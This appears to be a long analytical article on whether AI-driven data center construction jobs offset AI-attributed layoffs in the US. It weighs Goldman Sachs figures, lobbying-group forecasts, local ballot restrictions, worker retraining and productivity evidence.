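Estimates of the permanent staff have grown along with the campus. The developers at first guaranteed the city only 57 jobs, although the local development corporation expected about 100 from the first phase. Construction Owners, a trade publication, later put the figure at about 300 for the finished facility, or 4% of the peak construction crew. Those 300 people would have to work for almost 26 years to match the builders' 7,700 job-years. Companies typically write off a data center over 15 years, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's 2017 study *Data Centers*,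 and in that time the staff would work 4,500 job-years.

The Perryman Group's forecast for Abilene is much higher, at 31,050 job-years of construction and 2,350 lasting jobs. It covers two buildings followed by six more, apparently on the same campus. Its figures are higher because they include multiplier effects, meaning jobs at local suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their pay. For the forecast to be right, each job on the site would have to support about three others nearby. That seems high for a workforce that includes many people from out of town, though the firm may also have expected a larger crew.

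### The end of a project and the end of the boom

A construction worker who leaves a finished site may stay in the industry. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, which is critical of the industry, notes that electricians often travel across the country from one project to the next. Construction Owners interviewed one electrician, Blaine Boone, who trained in Northern Virginia and now tests backup systems at data centers closer to his home in Maryland. An electrician who works at three sites in three years is counted in three companies' announcements but only once in any month's payroll count.

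Total employment therefore depends on how many projects start. If 20 data centers start every month and each employs 800 people for 18 months, then after the first 18 months, 360 sites are active and employ 288,000 workers. Employment stays at that level as long as another 20 start each month, even though no job lasts longer than 18 months.

Now suppose starts fall to ten a month. Twenty sites still finish each month, so employment shrinks by 8,000 a month for 18 months, until it settles at 144,000. The decline begins while every existing site is still working normally. Employment also stops growing even if starts only level off. Goldman's 319,000 jobs therefore largely reflect projects that companies decided on a year or more ago.

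Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, updated in July 2026, describes a second data center under construction beside the first in Abilene, with a projected cost of $25.5 billion and work continuing to the end of 2027. OpenAI and Oracle originally planned to use it. Nvidia and Meta then reportedly showed interest, and Microsoft eventually took it over. As long as demand is that strong, construction workers can keep their jobs even if a project loses its customer.

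Some work will also outlast the boom, though it won't employ crews of 7,000. Owners start to repair, replace and upgrade equipment in about the third year of operation, according to the Chamber's study, and they need electricians and cooling contractors for part of that. This work will grow with the number of data centers.

### The forecast of 4.7 million jobs

The American Edge Project forecasts 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 permanent jobs operating data centers, according to CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers*.

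CBS News describes the group as a policy advocacy organization that Meta formed. Meta has also given it $34 million, according to CNBC reporting summarized in The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group*. The group campaigns against regulating AI. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reported that it spent at least $150,000 on Facebook ads for that campaign in about five months. Meta builds data centers and needs towns to accept them, so it benefits from a high forecast.

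The group published the forecast with TECNA, an association of technology councils. Their announcement, *AI is Fueling Jobs, Investment, and Growth Across All 50 States*, combines the two figures into "5.4 million temporary and permanent jobs" from 2,788 data centers that companies are building or have announced. It doesn't specify whether the temporary total is in jobs or job-years, or whether it includes work outside construction.

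The American Edge Project almost certainly took the Chamber's figure for construction jobs and multiplied it by the number of planned data centers. The Chamber's 2017 study estimated 1,688 jobs during the construction of a typical data center, and multiplying that by the 2,788 planned data centers gives 4.706 million. The forecast comes to about 1,686 temporary jobs and exactly 250 permanent ones for each data center. The group's Arkansas figures also fit. It forecast nearly 12,000 construction jobs and 1,750 permanent ones for seven planned data centers there, according to Axios' *Arkansas is a data center growth spot* (2025). Seven times 1,688 is 11,816, and seven times 250 is 1,750.

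If so, many of the 4.7 million jobs aren't in construction. The Chamber's 1,688 jobs include the builders, their suppliers' employees and the people who serve all of them when they spend their wages, although its summary describes all 1,688 as workers whom a data center "employs" while it is being built. According to the study's method section, the figure comes from multiplying $123.5 million of local building and installation work by a government multiplier of 13.666 jobs per $1 million.

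The figures are also closer to job-years than to jobs, because the multiplier gives the same result whether the $123.5 million takes one year or two to spend. Total wages in the study come to about $46,000 per job, which looks like one year's pay at the time. Goldman's current level of 319,000 workers would need almost 15 years to complete 4.7 million job-years, or less if a large share of those job-years were at suppliers and restaurants.

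The forecast could be too low or too high. The Chamber's typical data center cost $215.5 million, a small fraction of what a large AI campus costs today, so 1,688 workers may be far too low for the biggest projects. But companies will never build some of the 2,788 planned data centers.

The permanent figure is harder to defend. A staff of 250 is reasonable for a campus like Abilene's, but that campus has eight buildings, each with fewer than 40 permanent jobs. If each of the same 2,788 data centers had a staff of 50, which is George Mason's figure for a typical data center, they would employ about 139,000 people. Even the Chamber's study found only 157 lasting jobs per data center, including those at suppliers and local businesses.

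*Artificial Jobs* (2026), a report by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a national moratorium on data centers, calculated that as few as 23,000 people held permanent data center jobs nationwide in 2024. The group estimated 7,600 jobs in Virginia and assumed the same number of jobs per unit of power everywhere else. Virginia's data centers are probably larger than average and need fewer people for the power they use, so the true national figure is likely to be higher. But the group makes a good case against a consulting firm's estimate of 603,000, which counted everyone in the data processing and hosting industry. Virginia has about a third of the country's data center capacity but only 4% of that industry's jobs.

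The most careful independent estimate is in *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by the economists Bahar and Wright, published by the Brookings Institution. They compared places where companies built data centers with places where companies announced them and then canceled. Data centers tend to go to counties that are already growing quickly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit them with that growth. In the decade after the first large data center opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, or about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county.

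Even if every one of the 2,788 planned data centers added that many, the total would be between 279,000 and 558,000, still below 697,000. It would probably be lower, since many will open in counties that already have a data center. The study is also limited because it relies on only 52 canceled projects and its data end in 2024, before the largest AI campuses opened.

### Whether the jobs are additional

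Even a long construction job may not add to employment. Suppose a data center contractor hires 100 electricians away from home builders. The country gains 100 jobs if the home builders replace them with apprentices who would otherwise have been out of work, but none if they can't find anyone and build fewer houses.

Goldman's estimate would still rise by the full 100 in the second case, as long as the home builders aren't in its group of exposed industries. So the 319,000 could overstate how many more people are working, even if Goldman calculated it correctly.

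Construction employment was flat in 2025 even though electrical contractors were hiring. This could be because data centers took workers from other builders, in which case few of the data center jobs are additional. It could also be because home builders lost customers and data centers hired people who would otherwise have been unemployed, in which case most of the jobs are additional.

We can tell these apart by finding out how scarce the workers are. In September 2026, the staffing company Kelly Services reported an acute shortage of skilled workers for data centers (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). Kelly makes its money by finding workers for employers, so it has a reason to emphasize shortages. But Boone also said that there were "not enough people to do those jobs", and the Associated General Contractors of America reported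 that unemployment among construction workers had fallen to 3.5% in September. Kelly advised data center employers to recruit from telecommunications and from companies that run the power grid, which would leave the phone and power companies with vacancies.

The power industry will need the same trades. Evan Tylenda, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, estimated that the US will have to fill about 500,000 net new jobs by 2030 to meet growing demand for power, many of them for electricians, lineworkers and construction workers.

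A severe shortage should make pay rise quickly and projects run late, but the evidence for either is weak. Several construction jobs in Texas pay less than the national average despite the boom, according to Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?*, although low pay can still be rising fast. Bahar and Wright found no effect on local wages, but their data end before the recent surge. Data center spending could hardly have jumped in September if many sites had been waiting for electricians. Spending on housing and factories fell over the same year, so any delays may have been on those projects, though falling demand would also explain the drop.

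The share of data center construction jobs that are additional probably differs by trade. Home builders have been cutting jobs, so data centers can hire laborers, concrete workers and carpenters without taking them from other employers. A licensed electrician with high-voltage experience is much more likely to have left another job.

The shortage will probably ease, because high demand also brings new people into the trades. Engineering News-Record's *Meta Makes $115M Bet on Construction Labor Pipeline for AI Data Centers* reports that Meta is putting $115 million into a construction labor pipeline. Apprentices who become electricians this way can build power lines or hospitals after the boom. But training takes years, so it will add few electricians to current projects.

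Data centers also support jobs that Goldman's construction estimate leaves out. Makers of electrical equipment have invested $185 billion to expand their US plants since 2018, according to an industry association cited by Construction Owners. Greg Wright, who co-wrote the Brookings study, told CBS News that visiting crews need hotels and meals, so construction can raise local employment outside the site. In Abilene, sales tax revenue has at times grown by more than 10%.

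Estimates of these wider effects usually assume that workers are never scarce. The economist Michael Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that the models behind these estimates measure gross jobs, not net ones. If a restaurant in Abilene hires a cook from another restaurant, the model counts one new job. Some of the spending also moves from one town to another, because an electrician from Ohio who buys groceries in Abilene isn't buying them at home.

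Visiting crews can also raise costs for residents. Hunt and McAfee reported that the data centers had set off a housing crisis in Abilene, and Bahar and Wright found that home prices rose by 2% to 5% in places that got data centers. Such a city needs more houses at the same time that its builders can earn more by working on data centers.

### Local restrictions on building

Construction jobs could disappear for economic reasons, such as technology companies spending less on AI, but public opposition now also threatens them. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

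CNBC described all 41 local ballot measures as proposals to restrict construction. The election reference site Ballotpedia gives more detailed results in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

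| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved: full bans | 5 |
| Approved: partial bans | 12 |
| Approved: six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved: zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved: non-binding opposition | 2 |
| Defeated: non-binding support | 7 |
| Defeated: rezoning, permitted use or negotiating terms | 6 |

Nine of the 40 votes against data centers had no legal force, and four of the others concerned pieces of land in one Ohio town. If each of the 17 full and partial bans stopped one project with 800 workers, the country would have 13,600 fewer construction jobs at a time, about 4% of Goldman's figure. That is probably too high, because a developer can often build in the next county, where the crews would work instead.

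Opposition matters more if it leaves developers with fewer other places to build. More than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums when Bahar and Wright published their study. Local restrictions are now in place in 24 states, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*. In June 2026, Monterey Park, California, became the first place where voters banned data centers outright, with 86% in favor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed pausing all new large AI data centers nationwide, which would leave developers nowhere in the country to move a project.

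Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide data center moratorium, partly to protect a $550 million project in Jay, a town of about 4,600 people that had lost its largest paper mill. Third Way, a policy group, reported that the project should bring hundreds of construction jobs and more than 100 permanent ones. In November, three Maine communities voted for local moratoriums.

Texas is a more serious case for construction workers because it had 442 data centers planned or under construction in late 2025, about 16% of the national total. In *The next data center bottleneck isn’t power. It’s public support*, Thompson (2026) called the state's steps to slow development a wake-up call for builders. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reports that the state has put a moratorium on data center approvals, but that nearly $90 billion of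 projects there are already under construction. Crews on those sites can presumably keep working, and some, such as the crew on Microsoft's Abilene project, have work until the end of 2027. Employment could therefore hold up for a year or more after approvals stop.

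## Whether the construction jobs make up for the layoffs

Goldman Sachs's construction figure is larger than its layoff count, so it is tempting to subtract one from the other. The argument is that AI cost Americans 208,000 jobs and created 319,000, and has therefore added 111,000. That conclusion holds only if all of the following are true:

- Both figures count the same kind of thing.
- They cover the same period.
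- AI caused both the layoffs and the construction jobs.
- Neither figure leaves out anything large.
- A job gained makes up for a job lost.

### What the subtraction gets wrong

The layoff figure is a running total of layoffs, while the construction figure is the number of jobs that exist now above the trend. Suppose an insurer lays off a claims clerk in 2024, and a second insurer hires her and then lays her off in 2026. If both companies blame AI, the layoff count rises by two, although only one person is out of work.

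A fairer comparison would use the number of laid-off people who still have no job. Nobody has counted them, but a government survey gives a rough idea. It covers people who lost a job from 2023 through 2025 after holding it for at least three years. Among those aged 25 to 54, 72.9% were working again by January 2026, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the same share of the 208,000 had found work, about 56,000 would still be out of work.

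The two figures also cover different periods. Goldman's construction figure starts sometime in 2022, between 5 and 16 months before the layoff count, so it may include growth from before ChatGPT came out. The best match is from May through October 2026, when the layoff count rose by 72,000 and the construction figure by 107,000, for a net gain of 35,000.

Construction hiring can exceed AI layoffs in one month and fall short of them the next. In October, employers blamed AI for 1,265 job cuts, while nonresidential specialty trade contractors added 7,900 jobs. In November, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, and the contractors added 8,800 jobs.

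AI also isn't the only cause of either number. Employers blame AI for some cuts they would have made anyway, and the contractors in Goldman's estimate also build chip factories and power lines. Companies would have built some of the data centers for ordinary cloud computing. These errors would cancel out only if they were the same size.

The layoff count omits jobs that employers never filled, and Elsie Peng's estimate for Goldman suggests that 192,000 jobs were lost to AI in a single year. The construction count omits jobs at the factories that supply data centers. In October 2026, makers of electrical equipment and appliances had about 18,600 more jobs than a year earlier, and makers of computers and electronics had 17,600 more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if AI were responsible for all of those added jobs, they would offset less than a fifth of the losses Peng estimated.

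Whether a new job makes up for a lost one depends partly on how many people are available to work. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) quotes Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, as saying the economy can't create many new jobs "because most people who want to work already have jobs." Weinberg thinks the economy is at or very near full employment. If he is right, few of the 319,000 construction jobs add to total employment.

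Other figures suggest that more workers are available than Weinberg thinks. In October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.1 million unemployed people and another 6 million who wanted a job but weren't classed as unemployed. A further 4.8 million were working part time but wanted full-time work. Hourly wages rose only 3% over the year to November, while prices rose about 3.7%. If employers had run out of people to hire, they would probably have had to raise pay faster.

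### How the balance changes

The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. The rows are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumption | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headline figures are comparable | 208,000 | 319,000 | +111,000 |
| Only May through October 2026 counts | 72,000 | 107,000 | +35,000 |
| Only laid-off people still without work count (27%) | 56,000 | 319,000 | +263,000 |
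| Half of the construction jobs are additional | 208,000 | 159,500 | −48,500 |
| AI's net drag was 11,000 jobs a month for all 42 months | 462,000 | 319,000 | −143,000 |
| The net drag rose steadily from zero to 16,000 a month over the 42 months | 336,000 | 319,000 | −17,000 |
| The net drag rose in that way, and half of the construction jobs are additional | 336,000 | 159,500 | −176,500 |

With Goldman's layoff count, the balance is positive only if at least 65% of the construction jobs are additional. Nobody has measured that share.

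The rows that use the net drag are closer to a fair comparison, because they compare missing jobs with extra jobs. But Goldman estimated the drag only for recent periods. A steady drag of 11,000 jobs a month since May 2023 is almost certainly too high for the early months, when few companies used AI for much. A gradual rise is more plausible, though the straight line in the table is a guess made for convenience. These rows may also count some construction jobs twice, since Peng's estimate already includes some of the hiring for data centers.

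### Why the comparison is still useful

The best reason to report the two numbers together is that they show the size of two visible effects of AI. A reader who saw only one of them might think that AI only destroys jobs or only creates them. Lichtenberg warned that the numbers weren't directly comparable, and he never claimed a net gain of 111,000 jobs. He could be right that construction is AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring even if AI has reduced total employment.

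Goldman's economists have made a similar comparison with figures that match better. 赵 describes their note of 22 October in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰* (roughly, "25% of jobs gone in five years"). The economists found that job growth over the previous three months in the industries most exposed to AI was about 10,000 below its long-term trend, and that extra hiring for AI-related construction had largely offset this shortfall. The shortfall and the extra hiring are both measured against a trend over the same months, and the shortfall includes jobs that companies cut without an announcement.

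This is the strongest evidence that the construction jobs roughly balance the losses, at least for now. But it isn't clear whether the 10,000 is a monthly figure or a three-month total. It also covers only the most exposed industries, so it leaves out office jobs that AI has replaced in, say, a hospital or a car company.

The October note also casts doubt on the 319,000 figure. If construction hiring "largely" offset a loss of 10,000 jobs a month, it probably added a little less than 10,000 a month, which is close to the pace Goldman reported in the spring. If the 10,000 was a three-month total, construction added only about 3,000 a month. Either figure is far below the 18,000 a month implied by the rise in the estimate since May, which makes it more likely that a revision or a change of method explains part of that rise.

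### Compared with all US jobs and layoffs

Both numbers are small compared with the whole labor market. US employers had about 159.2 million jobs on their payrolls in November, based on the October total and the latest revisions. The 208,000 layoffs equal 0.13% of that, the 319,000 construction jobs 0.20%, and the difference of 111,000 jobs 0.07%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a monthly change in payroll employment statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000, so a gain of 111,000 would fall short even if all the jobs had appeared in one month.

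US employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October, according to Carter (2026), in *Job Market*. Goldman counted about 1,200 layoffs blamed on AI that month, fewer than one in a thousand. Its 42-month total equals about four days of layoffs at October's pace. May's record of 38,579, from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, would be about 2.5% of October's layoffs. The comparison is loose, partly because the official figure of 1.567 million includes people fired for poor performance.

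The government's survey of people who lost jobs shows a similar pattern over a longer period. It counted 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 through 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, for 2021 through 2023. By the end of 2025, employers had blamed AI for 71,825 announced cuts, equal to about 1% of the 7.4 million.

If AI had added the difference of 111,000 jobs in 2025, it would have accounted for nearly all of the country's net job growth that year. Employers added 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), or about 116,000 over the year. Growth has been faster in 2026, averaging 86,000 jobs a month through October, or about 70,000 after the latest revisions and November's loss.

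### From an office to a building site

Even if the totals were equal, most of the people laid off would not get the new jobs. In December, Goldman's economists saw AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. The construction jobs are for electricians, cooling specialists, concrete workers and the people who manage them. Evan Tylenda of Goldman Sachs said that knowledge workers displaced by AI may be less suited to the work most in demand.

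Training is the clearest obstacle. An electrician's apprenticeship in the US usually takes four or five years and combines paid work with classes. Someone who began one when construction of a data center started wouldn't qualify until long after it opened.

Apprentices work on building sites from the start, under supervision, and count as construction employees from their first paycheck, so a laid-off customer service worker could hold one of these jobs within months. General laborers need even less training. Getting hired may be harder, because contractors can choose people with experience. In October, 363,000 unemployed people had last worked in construction, more than the 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI in Goldman's count. Some of them used to build houses and would also need training for a data center, but they already know how a building site works.

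The change in pay would depend on the old job. Electricians generally earn more than customer service workers and less than programmers. As an invented example, suppose an apprentice electrician earns $40,000 in the first year and gets a $10,000 raise every year, for a total of $220,000 over four years. A customer service worker who used to earn $42,000 a year would make $52,000 more over those four years than in her old job, while a programmer who used to earn $80,000 would make $100,000 less. But the old job is gone, so the more useful comparison is with the other jobs the worker could get now. If the programmer's best other offer is $45,000 in a shop, the apprenticeship pays more from the second year on.

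Age also affects how much a worker gains from retraining. A 24-year-old programmer who qualifies in a trade at 28 has decades to benefit from the training. A 52-year-old call center supervisor would have about ten years, in physically demanding work, and might have to support a family on an apprentice's pay while training.

Location can also be an obstacle, since many large projects are in smaller towns such as Abilene, Texas, and St. Francisville, Louisiana. Moving from site to site, as many electricians do, is hard for someone with a mortgage and children in school, and especially for someone who used to work from home.

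Some of the new construction jobs are in offices. The official figures count everyone at an electrical contractor as a construction employee, including the people who answer the phone, prepare bids and run the payroll. A customer service worker could move into one of these jobs without learning a trade. But these office jobs may not be safe for long, because dispatchers and payroll clerks are on Goldman's list of 25 occupations that earlier technology hit hardest.

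Many people who lose office jobs will look for another office job first, and some will find one. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings rose from September to October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. But the hiring rate didn't rise, so these openings hadn't yet led to more jobs. Insurers and related businesses employed about 90,000 fewer people in October than a year earlier.

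Tylenda also pointed to strong demand for low-wage workers such as cleaners and home health aides, and recent hiring fits this. Home health care services added about 80,000 jobs in the year to October, and courier companies have added 71,000 since February. Construction as a whole added about 124,000 in the year to October. A laid-off customer service worker could probably get a job delivering packages much more easily than an apprenticeship, but it may well pay less than their old job.

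### What happens to people displaced by technology

Two Goldman studies show how much losing a job to technology can harm workers. In the first, from April 2026, economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 people in two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980, then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with other workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the results in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*.

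People displaced by technology took about a month longer to find new work than others who lost their jobs, and their pay fell by over 3% more. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. If two people each earned $50,000 and the one who kept her job saw her pay rise by 20% after inflation, to $60,000, the one displaced by technology would end the decade at about $55,000.

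Mei and Rindels blame much of this on the jobs workers took next. The technology that eliminated their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable, so workers tended to move into more routine jobs that needed less analysis and fewer social skills. Those who lost jobs between 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

Retraining helped somewhat. People who took a vocational or technical course within three years saw about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. They may have been more determined or had more savings than those who didn't enroll, so the courses may explain only part of these differences.

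In October, Mei found that people who had lost jobs since 2025 in occupations exposed to AI also took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, compared with three weeks longer for younger people.

These results are early, because the government asked about jobs lost through the end of 2025 and most AI-attributed layoffs have come since then. Few people who lost a job in 2025 could have been looking for work for a full year by January 2026, so the 10-point figure is probably based on a small group. Mei could also see only that someone had worked in an exposed occupation, not whether AI caused the layoff.

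Displaced workers in general have become less likely to match their old pay in a new job. Among those who lost a long-held full-time job from 2023 through 2025 and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. AI could explain only a small part of that drop, because employers blamed it for so few of the layoffs.

### Older workers, younger workers and the next recession

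Goldman's finding that older workers suffer more seems to conflict with research showing that AI hurts the young most. In the August research that PYMNTS covered, Goldman's own economists also found entry-level workers more vulnerable. In April, by contrast, Mei and Rindels wrote that young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other people displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more easily.

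The studies measure different people. Mei's data cover people who lost a job, while the Stanford payroll study found that the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 comes mostly from companies hiring fewer of them. Suppose an insurer lays off ten claims clerks in their fifties and stops hiring graduates, so ten young people never start there. The clerks appear in Mei's data and take a long time to find work. The graduates don't appear, because they had no job to lose. Young people can therefore have more trouble getting a first job and still recover faster if they lose one.

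Earlier technologies reduced employment mainly by causing more people to quit or be laid off. In the 25 occupations on Goldman's list, employment fell by an average of about 25% over five years. The rate at which people left rose in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 points, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. So far, AI seems to have reduced employment more by reducing hiring, at least for young workers.

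One possible reason is that the economy has been growing. In the October note, Joseph Briggs found that companies tend to automate and cut staff when the economy slows. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during periods of growth and fell sharply in recessions. In the 25 occupations, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate.

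If AI follows that pattern, a recession would bring more layoffs among older workers when new jobs are hardest to find. Mei and Rindels found that people displaced by technology fell even further behind other displaced workers during recessions, spending about three more weeks unemployed. Companies might also cut spending on data centers in a recession, so the construction jobs could disappear as the layoffs increased.

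Briggs also used the historical data to forecast that AI will displace up to 9% of workers, or 15 million people. He estimates that each 1% gain in productivity from technology displaces up to 0.6% of workers, and he assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15%. Goldman's 319,000 construction jobs would be enough for about 2% of those 15 million people.

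## Whether AI is so far a building boom more than a replacement of workers

Lichtenberg concluded from Goldman Sachs's two numbers that AI is, for now, more of an investment boom than a productivity revolution. This is a claim about investment and productivity, which don't always rise or fall with employment. A company can become more productive and keep all its staff by selling more, and AI can eliminate jobs in a few industries without changing national productivity much. Lichtenberg could therefore be right even if AI has replaced a fair number of workers.

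### Where the investment goes

Goldman estimates that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capital investment in 2026. In the US, investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Goldman calculates that figure by averaging the latest three months and annualizing the result, according to 财联社's *海外研选日报1202* (2026), a Chinese digest of bank research. Because Goldman compares investment with its 2022 level rather than with a trend, the $697 billion includes any growth in computer spending that would have happened without AI.

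Most of the money goes to equipment. In September, companies were spending roughly $95 billion a year on data center construction, about a seventh of the $697 billion. Much of the equipment is imported, so the factory jobs making it are abroad.

For the same reason, the boom adds less to the American economy than its size suggests. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, but AI investment to add only 0.6 percentage points to that year's GDP growth. Without semiconductors, which the official investment statistics undercount, the contribution falls to 0.2 points.

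### How many businesses use AI

Goldman takes its adoption figure from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. In November 2026, 25.0% of businesses were using AI and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. Usage was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

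These figures aren't comparable with any from before November 2025. Until then, the U.S. Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A bakery that had a chatbot write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one.

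Under the old question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a think tank. The first figure under the new question was 17.3%. About half of the 15-point rise from 10% to today's 25% therefore comes from the new wording.

Even the new question may miss some companies that use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares it with a European survey that lists eight kinds of AI and asks about each. About five times as many European companies used AI for any purpose as used it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, about 34% of American companies would have been using AI in early 2025, twice the share that the new question found that November.

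The survey also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper (Bonney and colleagues, 2026), found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. If the ratio between those two shares hasn't changed, firms using AI now employ about 44% of workers. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, 69% of businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the difference between surveys like these to how each one weights its answers.

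The 25% figure therefore understates how common AI is for the typical worker, and in computing and publishing more than 60% of businesses use it. But most use is limited. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT, and that 66% used it only for augmentation. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. These findings are good evidence for Lichtenberg's reading, although they predate the record layoff announcements of spring 2026.

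### Gains in particular tasks and in the whole economy

AI makes people more productive at particular tasks. The academic studies Goldman collects show an average gain of 23% where companies have used generative AI, and companies' own examples average 32%. In March, the median gain among companies that gave figures was around 30%, mainly in customer support and software development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Companies' figures probably overstate the typical gain, since only 10% of S&P 500 management teams had measured AI's effect on a specific use, and companies with disappointing results have little reason to publish them.

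Large productivity gains on some tasks can barely show up in national statistics. If AI makes a firm's employees 23% more productive at tasks that take 20 of every 100 working hours, those tasks will take about 16 hours instead, and the firm as a whole will become about 4% more productive. If firms like this employ a third of all workers, national productivity will rise by about 1.3%, or roughly 0.4% a year spread over three years. Other changes in the economy could easily hide a gain that small.

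The firm may not even get the 4%. Soto and colleagues point out that a bottleneck elsewhere can cancel a gain on one task. A programmer who writes code faster still has to wait for someone to review it. Rinehart (2026) made a similar argument in testimony to the US Senate and added that results depend heavily on what else a company invests in.

Executives may also overestimate the benefits of AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs, which doesn't suggest that firms were using AI mostly to replace people.

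Goldman's analysts also found in August that companies' earnings had not risen in step with their higher spending on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026). The December tracker showed no clear link between a company's exposure to AI and growth in its profit margins.

There are some early signs of wider gains. Over the past year, productivity grew slightly faster in industries that use more AI, according to the tracker. After the national figures were revised upward in March 2026, the economist Alex Imas concluded in his running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that AI was beginning to affect them. Carollo and colleagues disagree, because most of the recent pickup in US productivity came before generative AI had spread. Their argument is strong for the years up to 2025 but doesn't rule out a contribution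 from AI since then.

Slow productivity gains at this stage would be normal. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Elsie Peng found computers took about 15 years to raise productivity noticeably. Soto and colleagues also expect investment to come before measurable gains. In July, they thought the evidence fitted a "buildout phase" better than the start of widespread worker displacement.

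Companies are building because they expect a productivity revolution, so an investment boom now is not evidence against one later. According to 赵, Goldman calculates that users will have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI for cloud and application companies to earn the profits that investors seem to expect. If users paid for all of that by cutting jobs that cost $100,000 a year each, they would have to cut ten million jobs worldwide. They could also pay for it out of higher sales, without cutting any jobs.

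### Weaker job growth where companies use more AI

The best evidence against Lichtenberg's reading comes from the same tracker. Goldman found that, outside manufacturing, industries using more AI had weaker job growth and higher unemployment over the past three months. The relationship has emerged only recently.

| Goldman's findings | AI and job growth | AI and unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (Fortune) | No economy-wide relationship | No economy-wide relationship |
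| March 2026 (Lichtenberg) | Small, could be chance | Small, could be chance |
| October 2026 (赵) | Slightly negative, could be chance | Statistically significant |
| December 2026 (财联社) | Negative, statistically significant | Statistically significant |

If AI were holding back employment, one would expect a relationship that strengthens as more companies adopt AI. The industries where Goldman sees an effect from AI have also been losing about 11,000 jobs a month, the same rate as in June.

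But industries, like the occupations in the exposure studies, can differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Home health care uses little AI and is hiring because the population is aging, while software publishers use a lot of AI and may still be shrinking because they overhired during the pandemic. If Goldman included construction in its comparison, data center hiring could also exaggerate the link, as it could in Peng's estimate of the net drag.

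Causation could also run the other way, with companies in struggling industries adopting AI to save money. Bonney and colleagues' survey is evidence against this, at least for individual firms. Firms that used AI in more functions tended to be doing better commercially but were also more likely to have reduced employment. Weak sales are therefore a less likely cause of the cuts, though a firm that was already reorganizing might adopt AI and cut jobs at the same time.

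Three months is a short period, and Goldman's economists have tested for several relationships in edition after edition, so some are more likely to appear by chance. They found no significant link between AI use and wage growth or working hours. If AI were reducing demand for workers, employers would probably cut hours too, although wages can take longer to respond.

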